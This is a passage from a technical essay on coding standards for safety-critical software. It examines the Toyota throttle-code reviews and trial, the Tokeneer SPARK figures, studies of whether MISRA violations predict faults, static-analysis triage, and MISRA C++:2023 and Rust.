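If `start_walk` fails, both addresses are still null and therefore equal, so the function copies nothing and its caller cannot detect the failure. Later code then uses memory that the program never filled, which could expose the kernel's data to ordinary programs.

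The ignored error is real, but the slides do not establish how an attacker could trigger it. They show two possible failures. One is a memory allocation that might fail, but `memcpy_sglist` first sets the whole `walk` structure to zero, which makes the condition for that allocation false. The other occurs only if the kernel calls the function while handling a hardware interrupt.

A cast to `void` or a permit for all ignored return values would have removed this finding but left the flaw in the code. Without any exceptions, the finding would have been one of 2.6 million, and probably nobody would have looked at it. The permit for `_printk` helps because it is narrow enough for an engineer to check once.

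The exceptions that AI grants one at a time are harder to judge, because Gurvitz and colleagues do not report how often the AI sorts findings incorrectly. The more serious error is to put a dangerous finding in the "deviated" group, since it may end up in a product with a plausible justification attached, while a harmless finding in the "potential issue" group only takes time to check. NVIDIA does review its deviation records. Engineers could estimate the error rate by examining a random sample of the "deviated" findings without seeing the AI's explanations.

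## Reviewing source code after an accident: Toyota's throttle control

Teams usually judge rule violations before a product goes on sale, but reviewers examined Toyota's throttle code after fatal crashes, to find out whether it could have caused them. NASA examined the throttle software of the 2005 Toyota Camry and reported in 2011 that it had found no fault that explained drivers' complaints of unintended acceleration. Two years later Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, told an Oklahoma jury that the software was defective and had probably caused a fatal crash. The jury found against Toyota. Accounts of the case often cite NASA's count of over 7,000 MISRA violations and Barr's count of over 80,000, but neither reviewer traced an accident to any of these violations.

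### The complaints

The throttle is the valve that lets air into the engine, so opening it makes a car accelerate. From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the Camry's mechanical link between pedal and throttle with sensors, a motor and software. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* reports that the US road safety agency (NHTSA) received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyota vehicles. Complaints rose with publicity, but NASA's team saw no consistent rise when Toyota's models switched to electronic throttles.

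The investigations grew after August 2009, when a Lexus crashed at over 100 mph near San Diego and killed all four people in it. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Philip Koopman, 2014) describes this crash and the litigation that followed. Koopman testified against Toyota and did not see the source code himself. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles for floor mats and sticking pedals, but neither recall covered the 2005 Camry.

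### Two reviews of the same software

NHTSA asked NASA for help in March 2010. Barr started later, after lawyers for people suing Toyota hired him, as he explains in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The details of his review below come from *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he prepared for the trial.

| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | Four months | About 18 months |
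| Place | Offices of Toyota and its lawyers | A secure room in Maryland |
| Code | Main processor, mostly of the 2005 four-cylinder Camry | Main processor and monitor chip, several models from 2002 to 2010 |
| Methods | Four static analysers, including a compiler; model checking; simulation; timing analysis | Source review by Barr and three or more colleagues; stack analysis; complexity measures |
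| Tests on cars | Six cars whose owners had complained | 2005 and 2008 Camrys, by other experts |

The main processor's program had about 296,000 lines of C, not counting comments and blank lines. NASA checked six simplified models of the software with Spin, a model checker that explores every possible order of events in a model. Three passed. Two revealed potential problems, but only with unrealistic delays. The check of the sixth, which covered how the software learns the pedal's released position, was inconclusive because the team had no accurate simulation of the rest of the car.

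NASA's tools found no software defect that could cause unintended acceleration by itself. But NASA warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software had no errors. The US Transportation Secretary was less careful, and Koopman quotes his announcement that there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas".

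NASA relied partly on wrong information, listing error-correcting memory among the car's protections when the 2005 Camry's main processor had none. Barr adds that NASA did not receive the source code of the monitor chip, which is supposed to catch failures of the main processor. NASA's experts therefore could not determine in four months of work how well the car was protected against memory errors.

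Outsiders cannot repeat either review because Toyota's code is confidential. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of the official investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies reached their conclusions. Barr also worked under confidentiality agreements.

### What the reviewers saw in the code

Both reviewers criticised the number of global variables, which any part of the program can read or change. NASA gives two totals, 9,273 and 11,528, depending on what it counted. Its breakdown by task adds up to only 1,479 variables that two or more tasks accessed. Each of these needs protection against data races. Toyota said its engineers had checked every access by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks. It checked a small random sample and found no discrepancies.

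Many functions were also very long or complicated. Cyclomatic complexity, a common measure, is one more than the number of decisions in a function. Barr found 67 functions that scored above 50, a level he calls untestable. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored 146, with 1,300 lines and no unit test plan, according to the testimony Koopman cites. Such a function is hard to test and easy to break, but it may still work correctly.

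The reviewers' figures differ most on stack use. The stack was 4,096 bytes, and Toyota's analysis tool calculated that the program would need at most 1,688, or 41%. But according to its manual, the tool cannot handle recursion, which the code used in three places. Toyota told NASA that no path through the code could recurse more than once. NASA traced one of the three and found that it recursed twice, which Toyota's engineers confirmed.

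Barr calculated stack use of 94% even without the recursion, which left about 246 bytes for it. Toyota had missed calls made through pointers, about 350 library and assembly-language functions, and the memory that the operating system needs to switch between tasks. If the stack overflowed, it could overwrite the operating system's data, which Barr's diagram shows next to the stack. He concluded that an overflow was possible, but his slides do not report one in an actual car.

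### How a task could fail unnoticed

Barr's main argument concerned one of the program's 24 tasks, which he called "Task X" in public because of the confidentiality agreements. In simplified form, the design was:

```c
/* Task X */
throttle_command = command_from_pedal();
run_fail_safes();

/* Motor control task */
move_throttle(throttle_command);
```

If Task X stops, the motor control task keeps using the last throttle command, and pressing or releasing the accelerator has no effect. All five fail-safe modes stop too, because they are part of Task X. Barr says a single wrong bit in the operating system's data can stop a task. A software fault or a particle of radiation hitting the memory chip can corrupt that bit.

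Toyota protected many important variables by storing a second copy with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a change to either copy. NASA found this protection for throttle control variables and counted it in the car's favour. According to Barr, however, Toyota had not protected the throttle command or the operating system's list of tasks. While Task X is running, it replaces a corrupted throttle command within 8 milliseconds, but the wrong value can remain once the task has stopped.

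The car also had a watchdog, a hardware timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. Toyota reset the timer from a clock-triggered routine that kept running when most tasks had stopped. For 15 of the 24 tasks, tests by experts from both sides found at least one car that failed to detect the task's loss. The watchdog detected the loss of only one task. Eight of the 15 only controlled the spark in individual cylinders, so stopping one of them would not open the throttle.

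The tests of Task X are more worrying. In one, a Camry set to cruise at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph after the task stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The monitor chip can detect the failure when the driver presses or releases the brake, and it then cuts the fuel or stalls the engine. But if the driver is already braking when the task stops, the chip doesn't act until they take their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

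Koopman identified another single point of failure, a component whose fault can make the whole system fail. The accelerator pedal had two sensors so that the software could compare their readings, but both signals passed through the same input circuit on one chip. A fault there could corrupt both readings and still leave them looking valid.

### From the code to the crash

Bookout v. Toyota concerned a crash in 2007. Jean Bookout, aged 76, left an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed, as *Embedded Expert* (2013) recounts. She was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The case against the software combined several kinds of evidence:

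| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Task X set the throttle command and ran the fail-safes | Observed in the code |
| Nothing protected the throttle command from corruption | Observed in the code |
| With Task X stopped, a car can speed up without any fail-safe acting | Shown in car tests |
| The throttle was open while Bookout was braking | Inferred from skid marks and stopping distance |
| Task X had stopped | Inferred by ruling out other causes |

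Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He considered the failure of Task X more likely than not, because inspections had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no trapped pedal, and there was testimony that the driver was alert and braking. There was no direct evidence from the car either way, because restarting it would have cleared the fault and the software kept no record of such failures.

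Barr's explanation requires that Bookout was braking when the task stopped and never fully released the brake pedal, because otherwise the monitor chip should have intervened. A driver who is braking has normally released the accelerator, so a throttle stuck at its last command would be nearly closed. The fault therefore probably also had to change the throttle command, not just stop the task. Barr argued that one memory corruption could do both, but the tests of a stopped task do not show how likely that is.

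Koopman's rough estimate of how often hardware faults occur assumes 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours for each chip. At that rate, about 430,000 Camrys from one model year, each driven an hour a day, would have around 31 such faults a year. It is therefore reasonable to require protection against these faults, but most of them would not stop Task X and open the throttle. The estimate also does not make it much more likely that one of them caused this crash.

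Toyota blamed driver error. Its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and realised her mistake too late. That could also explain the 150 feet of skid marks, although the plaintiffs' experts argued that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. *Toyota Attacks Alleged Evidence of Accelerator Software Bug* (Bronstad, 2013) reports that, in a separate federal case, Toyota asked the court to exclude Barr's report as an improper new theory of the defect.

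Pedal error plausibly explains many of the complaints. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) concluded that it was the most likely cause when a car surged from a standstill or low speed and the driver reported that the brakes had not worked. In 2010 the agency inspected cars after alleged incidents and read their event recorders. Except in one case of a trapped pedal, drivers had been pressing the accelerator, and had braked at the last second or not at all. NHTSA attributed the few long incidents at high speed to floor mats rather than pedal error.

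The Oklahoma crash fits neither group well. The car was leaving a freeway, and nobody found evidence of a trapped pedal. The recorder in a 2005 Camry does not store data from before a crash, so investigators could not check which pedal Bookout had pressed.

NHTSA also found that the brakes could overcome a fully open throttle, but that pumping them repeatedly can use up the vacuum that assists them. In the agency's measurements, which Koopman cites, holding a car against a wide-open throttle took 15 to 44 pounds of force with the vacuum and an average of 175 pounds without it. A driver could therefore have braked hard and still failed to stop, whatever had opened the throttle.

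On 24 October 2013, the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and still denied that its throttle system was defective. The jurors had to decide only what was more likely than not, after hearing from experts hired by the two sides, so their verdict is not a technical finding about which fault occurred. The $1.2 billion penalty that Toyota accepted in 2014 is not evidence about the software either, because it concerned the company's statements about floor mats and sticking pedals.

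### What the violation counts measured

NASA checked only 35 MISRA rules, chosen because an in-house tool could check them easily. Most concerned macros, names that the compiler replaces with other text before it translates the program. The tool produced 7,134 reports:

| Reports | Rule | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2,763 | 19.7 | Macros used in place of functions |
| 2,659 | 19.6 | Use of `#undef`, which cancels a macro |
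| 1,617 | 19.4 | Form of macro definitions |
| 95 | Ten others | Nested comments, unions and other matters |

NASA does not name the edition of MISRA C it used, but its rule numbers match the 2004 edition. The 1998 edition numbered its rules in sequence. The ban on recursion, for example, was Rule 70 in 1998 and Rule 16.2 in 2004. Much of the code for a 2005 car must have been written before the 2004 edition came out. NASA says the code violated 14 rules, but its table lists Rule 19.4 twice, so the correct count is 13.

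The total leaves out violations that NASA found by other means. At least 105 `switch` statements lacked the `default` branch that MISRA also requires. The table has seven reports about unions, which let a program store different types of data in the same memory, but elsewhere the team counted 156 uses of them.

Barr checked "the full set" of rules and found more than 80,000 violations, a figure Koopman also cites from the trial transcript of 14 October. The total is higher than the earlier 7,000 mostly because Barr checked more rules. In his slides, he does not name the edition or tool he used, or break the total down by rule. He found about one violation for every four lines of code, a lower rate than NVIDIA's team found in Linux with a different edition and tool.

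The same code did much better on other measures. Coverity, one of NASA's analysers, issued 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, and NASA considers a figure near or below one a sign of well-managed development. Analysers look for different things, so these figures are compatible. NASA reviewed the warnings from its general analysers and found none that led to unintended acceleration. One warning identified a real error, in which the program wrote 17 bytes to a 16-byte array, but the team confirmed that it did no harm.

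Toyota had its own coding standard, which it said was older than MISRA C. Most of its 81 pages covered naming and layout. Like MISRA C at the time, it banned octal numbers and required a single `return` in each function, but it explicitly allowed unions. Toyota estimated that it followed about half of the MISRA rules. Barr rejected this estimate because he found only 11 MISRA rules in the standard, five of which the code violated. But code can follow a rule that is missing from its standard, so the two figures measure slightly different things. Toyota's program, for example, never allocated memory dynamically, although no Toyota rule forbade it. Barr also found that the code broke at least 32% of Toyota's own rules, which is stronger evidence of poor discipline than violations of rules the company had not adopted.

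Barr connected two MISRA violations to the safety mechanisms. The recursion made the maximum stack use uncertain, and the program ignored most of the operating system's error codes, which might have revealed a failed task. Neither he nor NASA showed that either violation had caused a crash. The recursion occurred in only three places, so a reviewer who started with the most frequently broken rules would have spent a long time on macros before reaching it.

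A large number of violations can show that a company did not enforce its rules, and Barr also used the number as evidence that the code probably contained more bugs. Koopman cites Toyota data that suggest one major bug for every 30 violations, but they came from infotainment software. Even a reliable ratio would only predict how many faults a program has, not show whether one of them opened a particular car's throttle.

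Full compliance with MISRA C would not have removed the main weaknesses that Barr described. The rules do not require a second copy of the throttle command, separate tasks for control and fail-safes, or a watchdog that checks every task. A Toyota manager testified that the company never received the monitor chip's source code from its supplier, so Toyota could not have run a MISRA checker on it.

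## Judging published figures for cost and defects

Favourable figures need the same scrutiny as the violation counts in the Toyota case. Developers usually promote a language subset by citing its defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC), and productivity in lines per day. Both are ratios, so a different choice of what to count can change them severalfold even when every reported number is accurate.

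| Question to ask | How the answer can change the figure |
|---|---|
| Who counted? | The developer and the customer both want their choice of method to look good |
| What counts as a defect? | The count may leave out errors in the requirements or the manual |
| Which lines are in the denominator? | Comments, generated code and old code can all lower the density |
| How long did the code run, and in how many copies? | Nobody reports failures in software that nobody uses |
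| What is the comparison? | An "industry average" may cover very different software |

### Tokeneer

Tokeneer controls entry to a secure room by checking a visitor's smart card and fingerprint. In 2003 Praxis rebuilt one component of it for the US National Security Agency (NSA), to test whether software could meet the stricter levels of a security standard, the Common Criteria, at a reasonable cost. The core is in SPARK, and the support software, which connects it to simulated devices, is in ordinary Ada. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006), in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software*, give these figures:

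| | Core | Support software |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9,939 | 3,697 |
| Lines per day while coding | 203 | 182 |
| Lines per day overall | 38 | 88 |

Three people working part-time spent 260 person-days on the project. Barnes and colleagues report zero defects, both in independent testing and after delivery.

The overall rates cover different activities, so they don't establish that the core took more than twice as much work per line. The core's rate of 38 lines per day is its 9,939 lines divided by all 260 days, including 41.6 days spent on the support software and integration. The support software's rate of 88 is its lines divided by those 41.6 days alone, with no share of the time spent on management, requirements or acceptance. Excluding the 41.6 days raises the core's rate to 46 lines per day.

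The 260 days also leave out the hours of SPRE, an outside company that did much of the testing, so the core seems to have taken less work than it did. The total includes only 10.4 days of system testing. In a footnote, Barnes and colleagues say that testing normally takes about 25% of the effort on a Praxis project. At that proportion, the whole project would have taken about 333 days, and the core's rate would have been 30 lines per day instead of 38.

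The coding rates are more informative. The engineers wrote SPARK at least as fast as ordinary Ada, so the extra effort went into other work, such as the design, the proofs and a 100-page specification in the mathematical notation Z. The count of 9,939 lines also excludes about 8,000 lines of contracts, which took further work to write.

A claim of "zero defects" depends on what counts as a defect. SPRE logged two failures within the scope of the study. Both were omissions from the user manual, so Barnes and colleagues do not count them as errors in the core. A customer could reasonably count them, because a guard who follows an incomplete manual may misuse the system. The testers also saw other failures, which they classified as out of scope. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006), a set of slides by Praxis's business manager, describes the result as "zero defect secure software".

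A count of coding errors also leaves out weaknesses in the requirements. Under the requirements here, the door stays unlocked for a set time after an authorised user enters, so the next person can walk in even if their card fails the check.

SPRE simulated a year of activity in about two weeks and concluded, with 90% confidence, that the core's reliability exceeded 0.9999. This means fewer than one failure in 10,000, but Barnes and colleagues do not say whether the unit is entries, hours or something else. They also do not say how much anyone used the software after delivery. It was a demonstration project, so the absence of later fault reports is weak evidence.

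All six authors had a stake in the project. They came from Praxis, the NSA, SPRE and a small firm, and the author from the small firm had also co-written Praxis's internal report on the project. The developers were experts in their own method, and the paper does not show whether anyone outside Praxis could follow it. Croxford quotes an NSA official as saying that the method produces code "more quickly and reliably and at lower cost than traditional methods", but nobody built the same component by traditional methods for comparison.

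### What later analysis found

The developers' openness made later criticism possible. The whole project archive became public in 2008, and that October Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, reported finding a probable logic error in less than an hour. The variable `AuditSystemFault` records whether anything has gone wrong with the audit log. In most places the program updates it with `or`, but after deleting a log file it uses `and`:

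```ada
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault or not OK;    --  elsewhere
AuditSystemFault := AuditSystemFault and not OK;   --  after deleting a file
```

With `and`, a successful deletion erases the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion goes unrecorded if there was no earlier fault. This is not a run-time error, so proving that the code has no run-time errors cannot reveal it. A postcondition stating that a recorded fault stays recorded would have revealed it.

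Spinellis also thought that repetitive code inflated the productivity figure. The program lists 17 log file names on 17 lines, though a short function could generate them. The developers may have written the names out because code that builds text from numbers is awkward to prove. Even so, lines per day is a poor measure of output, because a programmer who replaced the list with a function would appear less productive.

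*Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that outsiders and better tools had found five defects in the core by 2011. Two were harmless and three were potential security weaknesses. The defect density is therefore 0.5 per KLOC, or 0.3 for the potential security weaknesses alone. Both are good results.

One of the defects was an overflow. The program multiplied a number from a configuration file by 10 before checking its range, so a malformed file could stop the software, possibly with the door open. The original proofs had left out overflow checks because the tools of the time could not handle them well. Anyone who read "absence of run-time errors" in its current sense would have assumed the proofs covered overflow.

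Barnes explains that proving the remaining security properties would have revealed another of the three weaknesses, and examining test coverage could have revealed the last. The developers' accounts of coverage conflict. Croxford's slides list 100% coverage of statements and branches, but Barnes writes that the project would "ordinarily" have measured coverage, which implies that it did not.

The best evidence for the method is that reviewers found the most significant errors in the support software rather than in the SPARK core. The same engineers wrote both, so differences in skill cannot explain this. However, the core also had a formal specification and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SPARK.

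AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) describes a new proof of Tokeneer with then-current tools. A first translation of the code had left 234 checks unproved. AdaCore reduced these to 39, all justified by hand. It also planted four vulnerabilities, including a back door and a buffer overflow, and GNATprove detected all four. AdaCore, which sells GNATprove, chose the vulnerabilities itself, so the result does not show what share of real vulnerabilities the tool would find.

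### SHOLIS, MULTOS and the C-130J

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), by Steve King and three colleagues, compared how many faults proof and testing found for the effort spent on SHOLIS, the helicopter system for warships. Proof of the Z specification found more faults for the effort than any phase of testing. This is the source of the usual claim that proof was cheaper than testing on SHOLIS. But that proof was done before there was any code, so the result does not establish that proving SPARK code costs less than testing it.

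The MULTOS certificate authority is a security system for smart cards. Croxford reports 0.04 defects per KLOC, or one per 25,000 lines, and productivity of 28 lines per day. He mentions a one-year warranty but not the number of defects, the size of the system or how intensively the customer used it. The original source is a 2002 article by Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman in *IEEE Software*. Their system combined SPARK with ordinary Ada, C++ and other languages, so the defect figure describes Praxis's whole method rather than SPARK alone. The productivity figure is close to Tokeneer's once normal testing is included.

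Chapman co-wrote the original papers on SHOLIS, MULTOS and Tokeneer. The three projects are therefore one company's experience, not three independent confirmations.

The familiar figures for the C-130J transport aircraft are ratios. Peter Amey of Praxis reported in 2002 that the code was ten times better than the industry norm and that productivity was four times that of comparable programmes. The claims originated with Lockheed, the manufacturer, which had chosen SPARK. Without the numbers behind the ratios, a reader cannot tell what "better" refers to or which programmes were counted as comparable.

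### Do MISRA violations predict faults?

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen studied two projects at the chip maker NXP to find out whether MISRA violations point to real faults. Neither project had enforced a coding standard, so the violations were still in the code. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008) covers about 91,000 lines of driver software for a mobile television receiver. *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009) repeats the study on a larger television component.

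The researchers ran a checker for the 2004 edition of MISRA C on every version of the code and followed each violation through the project's history. If programmers later changed or deleted the line to fix a reported fault, the violation counted as a hit. A rule helps find faults if its violations have a higher hit rate than lines chosen at random.

| | Driver | Television component |
|---|---|---|
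| Versions examined | 214 | About 40 |
| Rules with at least one violation | 72 | 88 |
| Rules reported as better than chance | 9 | 10 |
| Rule 9.1, unset variables | 15 violations, 27% hits | 38 violations, no hits |
| Rule 14.7, single exit | 402 violations, 2% hits | 591 violations, no hits |

In the driver, 17% of all lines were part of a fix at some point, so the single-exit rule did much worse than chance at flagging such lines. Another 29 rules had no hits, though some had only one or two violations.

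Even the count of nine successful rules is too high, because four of those results could easily be luck. Each of the four rules had just two violations, one of which was a hit, and two lines chosen at random would include at least one hit about 31% of the time. Boogerd and Moonen counted these results as significant because they calculated the chance of getting one hit or fewer, when they needed the chance of one or more.

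The useful rules also differed between the projects. Boogerd and Moonen write that only Rule 8.1, on declaring functions before use, did well in both, but their tables show that Rule 12.13, which restricts the `++` and `--` operators, did too. Three of the ten useful rules for the television component concerned arithmetic conversions, as in the earlier overflow example, and one of the project's architects independently suspected that such conversions caused faults.

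In the television component, releases with more total violations per line did not have more faults per line, and a single rule produced 83% of all violations. That rule was probably the ban on comments that begin with `//`, which has by far the most violations in the table. Barr's inference that Toyota's violations indicate hidden bugs therefore needs evidence about which rules the code broke.

The method underestimates some rules. If programmers fix a fault by adding a missing test, they may not change any existing line, so no violation counts as a hit. Violations still in the code at the end count as misses, although some may point to faults that nobody has found. Results from one company's television software may not apply to brake controllers. Boogerd and Moonen recommend starting with a few rules that suit the project and adding others that prove useful. A supplier that has to claim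 MISRA compliance has less freedom to do this.

### How correcting a harmless violation can add a fault

Every change to working code can introduce a mistake. The loop below clears an array from the last element to the first. The variable `n` is an unsigned 16-bit integer that holds the array's length, which is never more than 100:

```c
/* before: mixes signed and unsigned types, but works */
for (int16_t i = n - 1; i >= 0; i--) { a[i] = 0; }

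/* after: types match, but the loop never ends */
for (uint16_t i = n - 1U; i >= 0U; i--) { a[i] = 0; }
```

The first version breaks MISRA's rules on mixing types. Making everything unsigned removes those warnings, but an unsigned number is never below zero, so `i` goes from 0 to 65,535 and the program writes far outside the array. A good checker would report the always-true condition here, but code with other mistakes of this kind can comply with every rule.

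Les Hatton, a long-standing critic of MISRA C, tried to calculate when such mistakes outweigh the benefits. In *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (2005), he checked seven commercial packages totalling about 135,000 lines, including an engine management system and a satellite communication system. He estimated that the 1998 edition produced about 50 harmless warnings for every real fault, and the 2004 edition about 35.

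Let f be the number of real faults that the rules detect, g the number of harmless violations, and p the probability that a correction introduces a new fault. If programmers correct everything:

```text
Faults before:   f
Faults after:    p × (f + g)
Worse if:        p × (f + g) > f
```

Hatton takes p = 0.15, the probability that a correction introduces a new fault, from a 1984 study by E. N. Adams of corrections to software products. He also assumes 8 detectable faults per KLOC, the average in his earlier work. With 35 harmless violations for each fault, programmers would make 288 corrections per KLOC, removing 8 faults and adding about 43. Using the same 0.15, Boogerd and Moonen calculated that 61 of the 72 rules in the driver had hit rates too low to justify correcting their violations.

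The result depends heavily on p. Adams studied corrections of real faults, which often change what a program does, whereas adding braces or a missing `U` is much less risky. At a ratio of 35 to 1, full correction makes the code worse only if p exceeds about 0.028. Nobody measured p for MISRA corrections in these studies. Hatton did not count the real faults in the seven packages. He had also published a competing subset of his own.

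His argument is strongest for old code that already works, because programmers who follow the rules from the start have few violations to correct later. A rule with many harmless violations can still be useful. Hatton found the rule on implicit integer conversions to be the noisiest in the 2004 edition, but it was one of the ten that helped to locate faults in NXP's television component.

### From 2,462 findings to eight

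Sorting a tool's findings can lower a defect density far more than correcting code. *Experience with static analysis*, a May 2026 talk by Robert Stroud of the British safety consultancy Adelard, gives an example (Stroud 2026). Adelard analyses software in safety-critical products that are already certified. In this case it ran the bug finder Polyspace on input and output modules for an industrial control system. The product was mature and widely used.

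| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Findings from the tool | 2,462 |
| Significant findings after a first review | 95 |
| Separate issues after merging related findings | 13 |
| Issues that led to a recommendation | 8 |

The density for the same code fell from 14.85 to 0.07 per thousand lines of code when the unit changed from tool messages to separate, significant issues. The line count also changed, from 165,785 to 120,499, and Stroud does not explain why in the slides. With the original line count, the final figure would be 0.05.

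Stroud quotes a 2006 judgement by John McDermid and Tim Kelly that about one fault per KLOC is world class and less than 0.1 is exceptional. The figure of 0.07 is within the exceptional range, but it counts only defects in eight categories that one tool found and the analysts considered significant. A program with a wrong braking formula could get the same score. The 0.07 is best read as a minimum for those categories.

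Six of the eight issues were race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two events. In one, a processor copied a 32-bit millisecond clock in two 16-bit halves. If the clock advanced from 65,535 to 65,536 between the two reads, the copy combined the old low half with the new high half and became 131,071. A timer that started from this value would run about 65 seconds too long.

The error can occur during a 100-nanosecond window that recurs every 65.536 seconds. Stroud calculates that a program reading the clock once a second would hit this window about once in 20.8 years. A year of testing on one device would have only about a 5% chance of revealing the error, but with 60 devices in use it would happen about every four months. A claim of "no failures in service" therefore means little without the number of devices and their operating hours.

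### What is known about productivity

The most detailed cost measurements concern static analysis in general, not SPARK or MISRA C. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) uses records from 35 projects at three organisations, one of which worked in avionics. Developers on these projects had logged their hours and every defect they removed.

Static analysis slightly reduced total effort and the defects left at the end. At one organisation, defect density after testing fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per thousand lines of code. When the avionics developers reviewed their own code with the tool, they removed 14% of the defects present. Inspections by colleagues then removed 68% of those that remained. Nichols therefore recommends using the tools in addition to inspections, not instead of them.

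These savings are estimates, because Nichols calculated what would have happened without the tools instead of comparing similar teams with and without them. He also left out the cost of licences and training and did not measure the effect of false positives. All three organisations already had unusually disciplined processes, so the results may differ elsewhere.

Productivity also varies too widely in his data for a single figure to mean much by itself. The fastest project, in avionics, added or changed 246,118 lines in 7,747 hours, or about 32 lines per hour. The slowest produced 83 lines in 1,297 hours. Even within the avionics organisation, the rates differed by a factor of four. Tokeneer's 38 lines per day could look good or bad, depending on which project a vendor compared it with.

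Learning costs are also uncertain. In 2006, Croxford told potential customers that engineers could learn Praxis's method quickly, while Barnes and colleagues wrote that the learning curve was steep for many organisations. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026), engineers at the defence company BAE Systems still describe the learning curve of formal methods as a possible major obstacle.

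If Tokeneer is typical, SPARK code takes about as long to write as ordinary Ada, but a company has to budget separately for specifications, proofs and training. AI agents may reduce the cost of the proofs, as vendors now claim. None of these studies measured the cost of full MISRA C compliance. A company can get a better estimate from a small trial on its own code if it records the hours spent on false positives and deviations as well as on corrections.

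## Choosing a newer subset: MISRA C++ and Rust

A team that starts a project in 2026 and wants to use neither C nor Ada has two realistic options. It can write C++, which extends C with classes and other ways of organising large programs, and follow the MISRA C++ rules, or it can write Rust, whose compiler enforces many similar rules.

### From a fighter jet to MISRA C++:2023

C++ inherits most of C's undefined behaviour and adds more. Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005), written for the F-35 fighter, took many rules from the 1998 edition of MISRA C and added others for C++ features. The aim was to replace dangerous C constructs with safer C++ ones, for example by using classes instead of unions.

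One of its more drastic rules banned unsigned arithmetic, because programmers would eventually mix unsigned values with signed ones. Lockheed Martin also banned dynamic casts in critical software for lack of tool support, but left open whether to allow them later. A dynamic cast checks at run time whether an object has the type the programmer expects, which is safer than assuming it does.

MISRA published C++ rules in 2008, for the 2003 version of the language. C++ changed considerably in 2011, and the rules did not cover the new features. AUTOSAR, the partnership of carmakers and suppliers, filled the gap in 2017 with guidelines for C++14. Rozenau writes in *Safety-critical software* that AUTOSAR adopted about 70% of MISRA's 2008 guidelines unchanged. The two organisations then merged their rules into MISRA C++:2023, which covers C++17. It has 175 rules and 4 directives, and it uses the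 same categories and compliance procedure as MISRA C.

The 2023 edition permits several things that earlier rules forbade. MISRA C++:2008 banned dynamic memory allocation, but Rule 21.6.1 now only advises against it. By 2023, C++ had better smart pointers, which release their memory automatically, and Rule 21.6.2 requires this kind of automatic management. It prevents most leaks and premature releases but not fragmentation or unpredictable delays, so a brake controller may still need the old ban. The 2023 edition also dropped the 2008 rule that every function must have a single exit.

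MISRA C++:2023 also changes the guidance on the functions that copy, move and destroy a class's objects, which the compiler supplies if the programmer does not. *What You Need to Know About the Next MISRA® Standard* (van den Beuken, 2023) explains that older guidance told programmers to declare all of them, while the preferred option in MISRA C++:2023 is to declare none if the compiler's versions are adequate. Writing them out creates opportunities for mistakes. AUTOSAR's example of compliant code declared every function but disabled moving, so programs could not store the objects in a standard list type. AUTOSAR later corrected the example, and MISRA C++:2023 forbids that combination.

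The new rules on type conversion are stricter than MISRA C's, because C++ functions can share a name and the compiler chooses between them by the types of their arguments. Suppose a program passes an 8-bit number to `set_limit`, which takes a `long`. If somebody edits a header file to add a second `set_limit` that takes an `int`, the compiler silently calls that one instead, because `int` is a closer match.

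Teams that move to the new edition should analyse the same code under both sets of rules, without changing the code or upgrading the tool in between. Otherwise, Qt's *Migration from MISRA C++:2008 or AUTOSAR to MISRA C++:2023* warns, people may think the code has improved because old warnings have disappeared.

MISRA C++ has already fallen behind the language again. Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done (again)!*, reports that the C++ committee finished C++26 in March 2026, had to reopen it after national bodies objected, and finished it again on 21 November. Most of the objections concerned contracts, a new feature for writing preconditions and postconditions. A team that follows MISRA C++:2023 can't use contracts yet, and C++26 does not require compilers to prove that they hold.

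### What the Rust compiler guarantees

Rust enforces ownership, the mechanism that SPARK adopted for its pointers, throughout the language. The following program starts two threads, which are Rust's equivalent of Ada's tasks:

```rust
fn main() {
    let mut speed: u16 = 0;
    std::thread::scope(|s| {
        s.spawn(|| speed = read_sensor());
        s.spawn(|| println!("{speed}"));   // rejected
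    });
}
```

The first thread borrows `speed` to change it, and the borrow lasts until both threads have finished. The second thread tries to read `speed` during that time, so the compiler rejects the program. The equivalent C program would compile, although its data race is undefined behaviour. In Rust, the programmer has to put `speed` behind a lock, much like a protected object in Ada, or make the program wait for the first thread to finish before reading `speed`.

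The same borrowing rules prevent one part of a program from freeing memory while another still holds a reference to it. The compiler also rejects any read of a variable that the program may not have set. It cannot check most array indexes in advance, so it adds run-time checks. Together, these measures provide memory safety and freedom from data races in safe Rust, the part of the language without exemptions.

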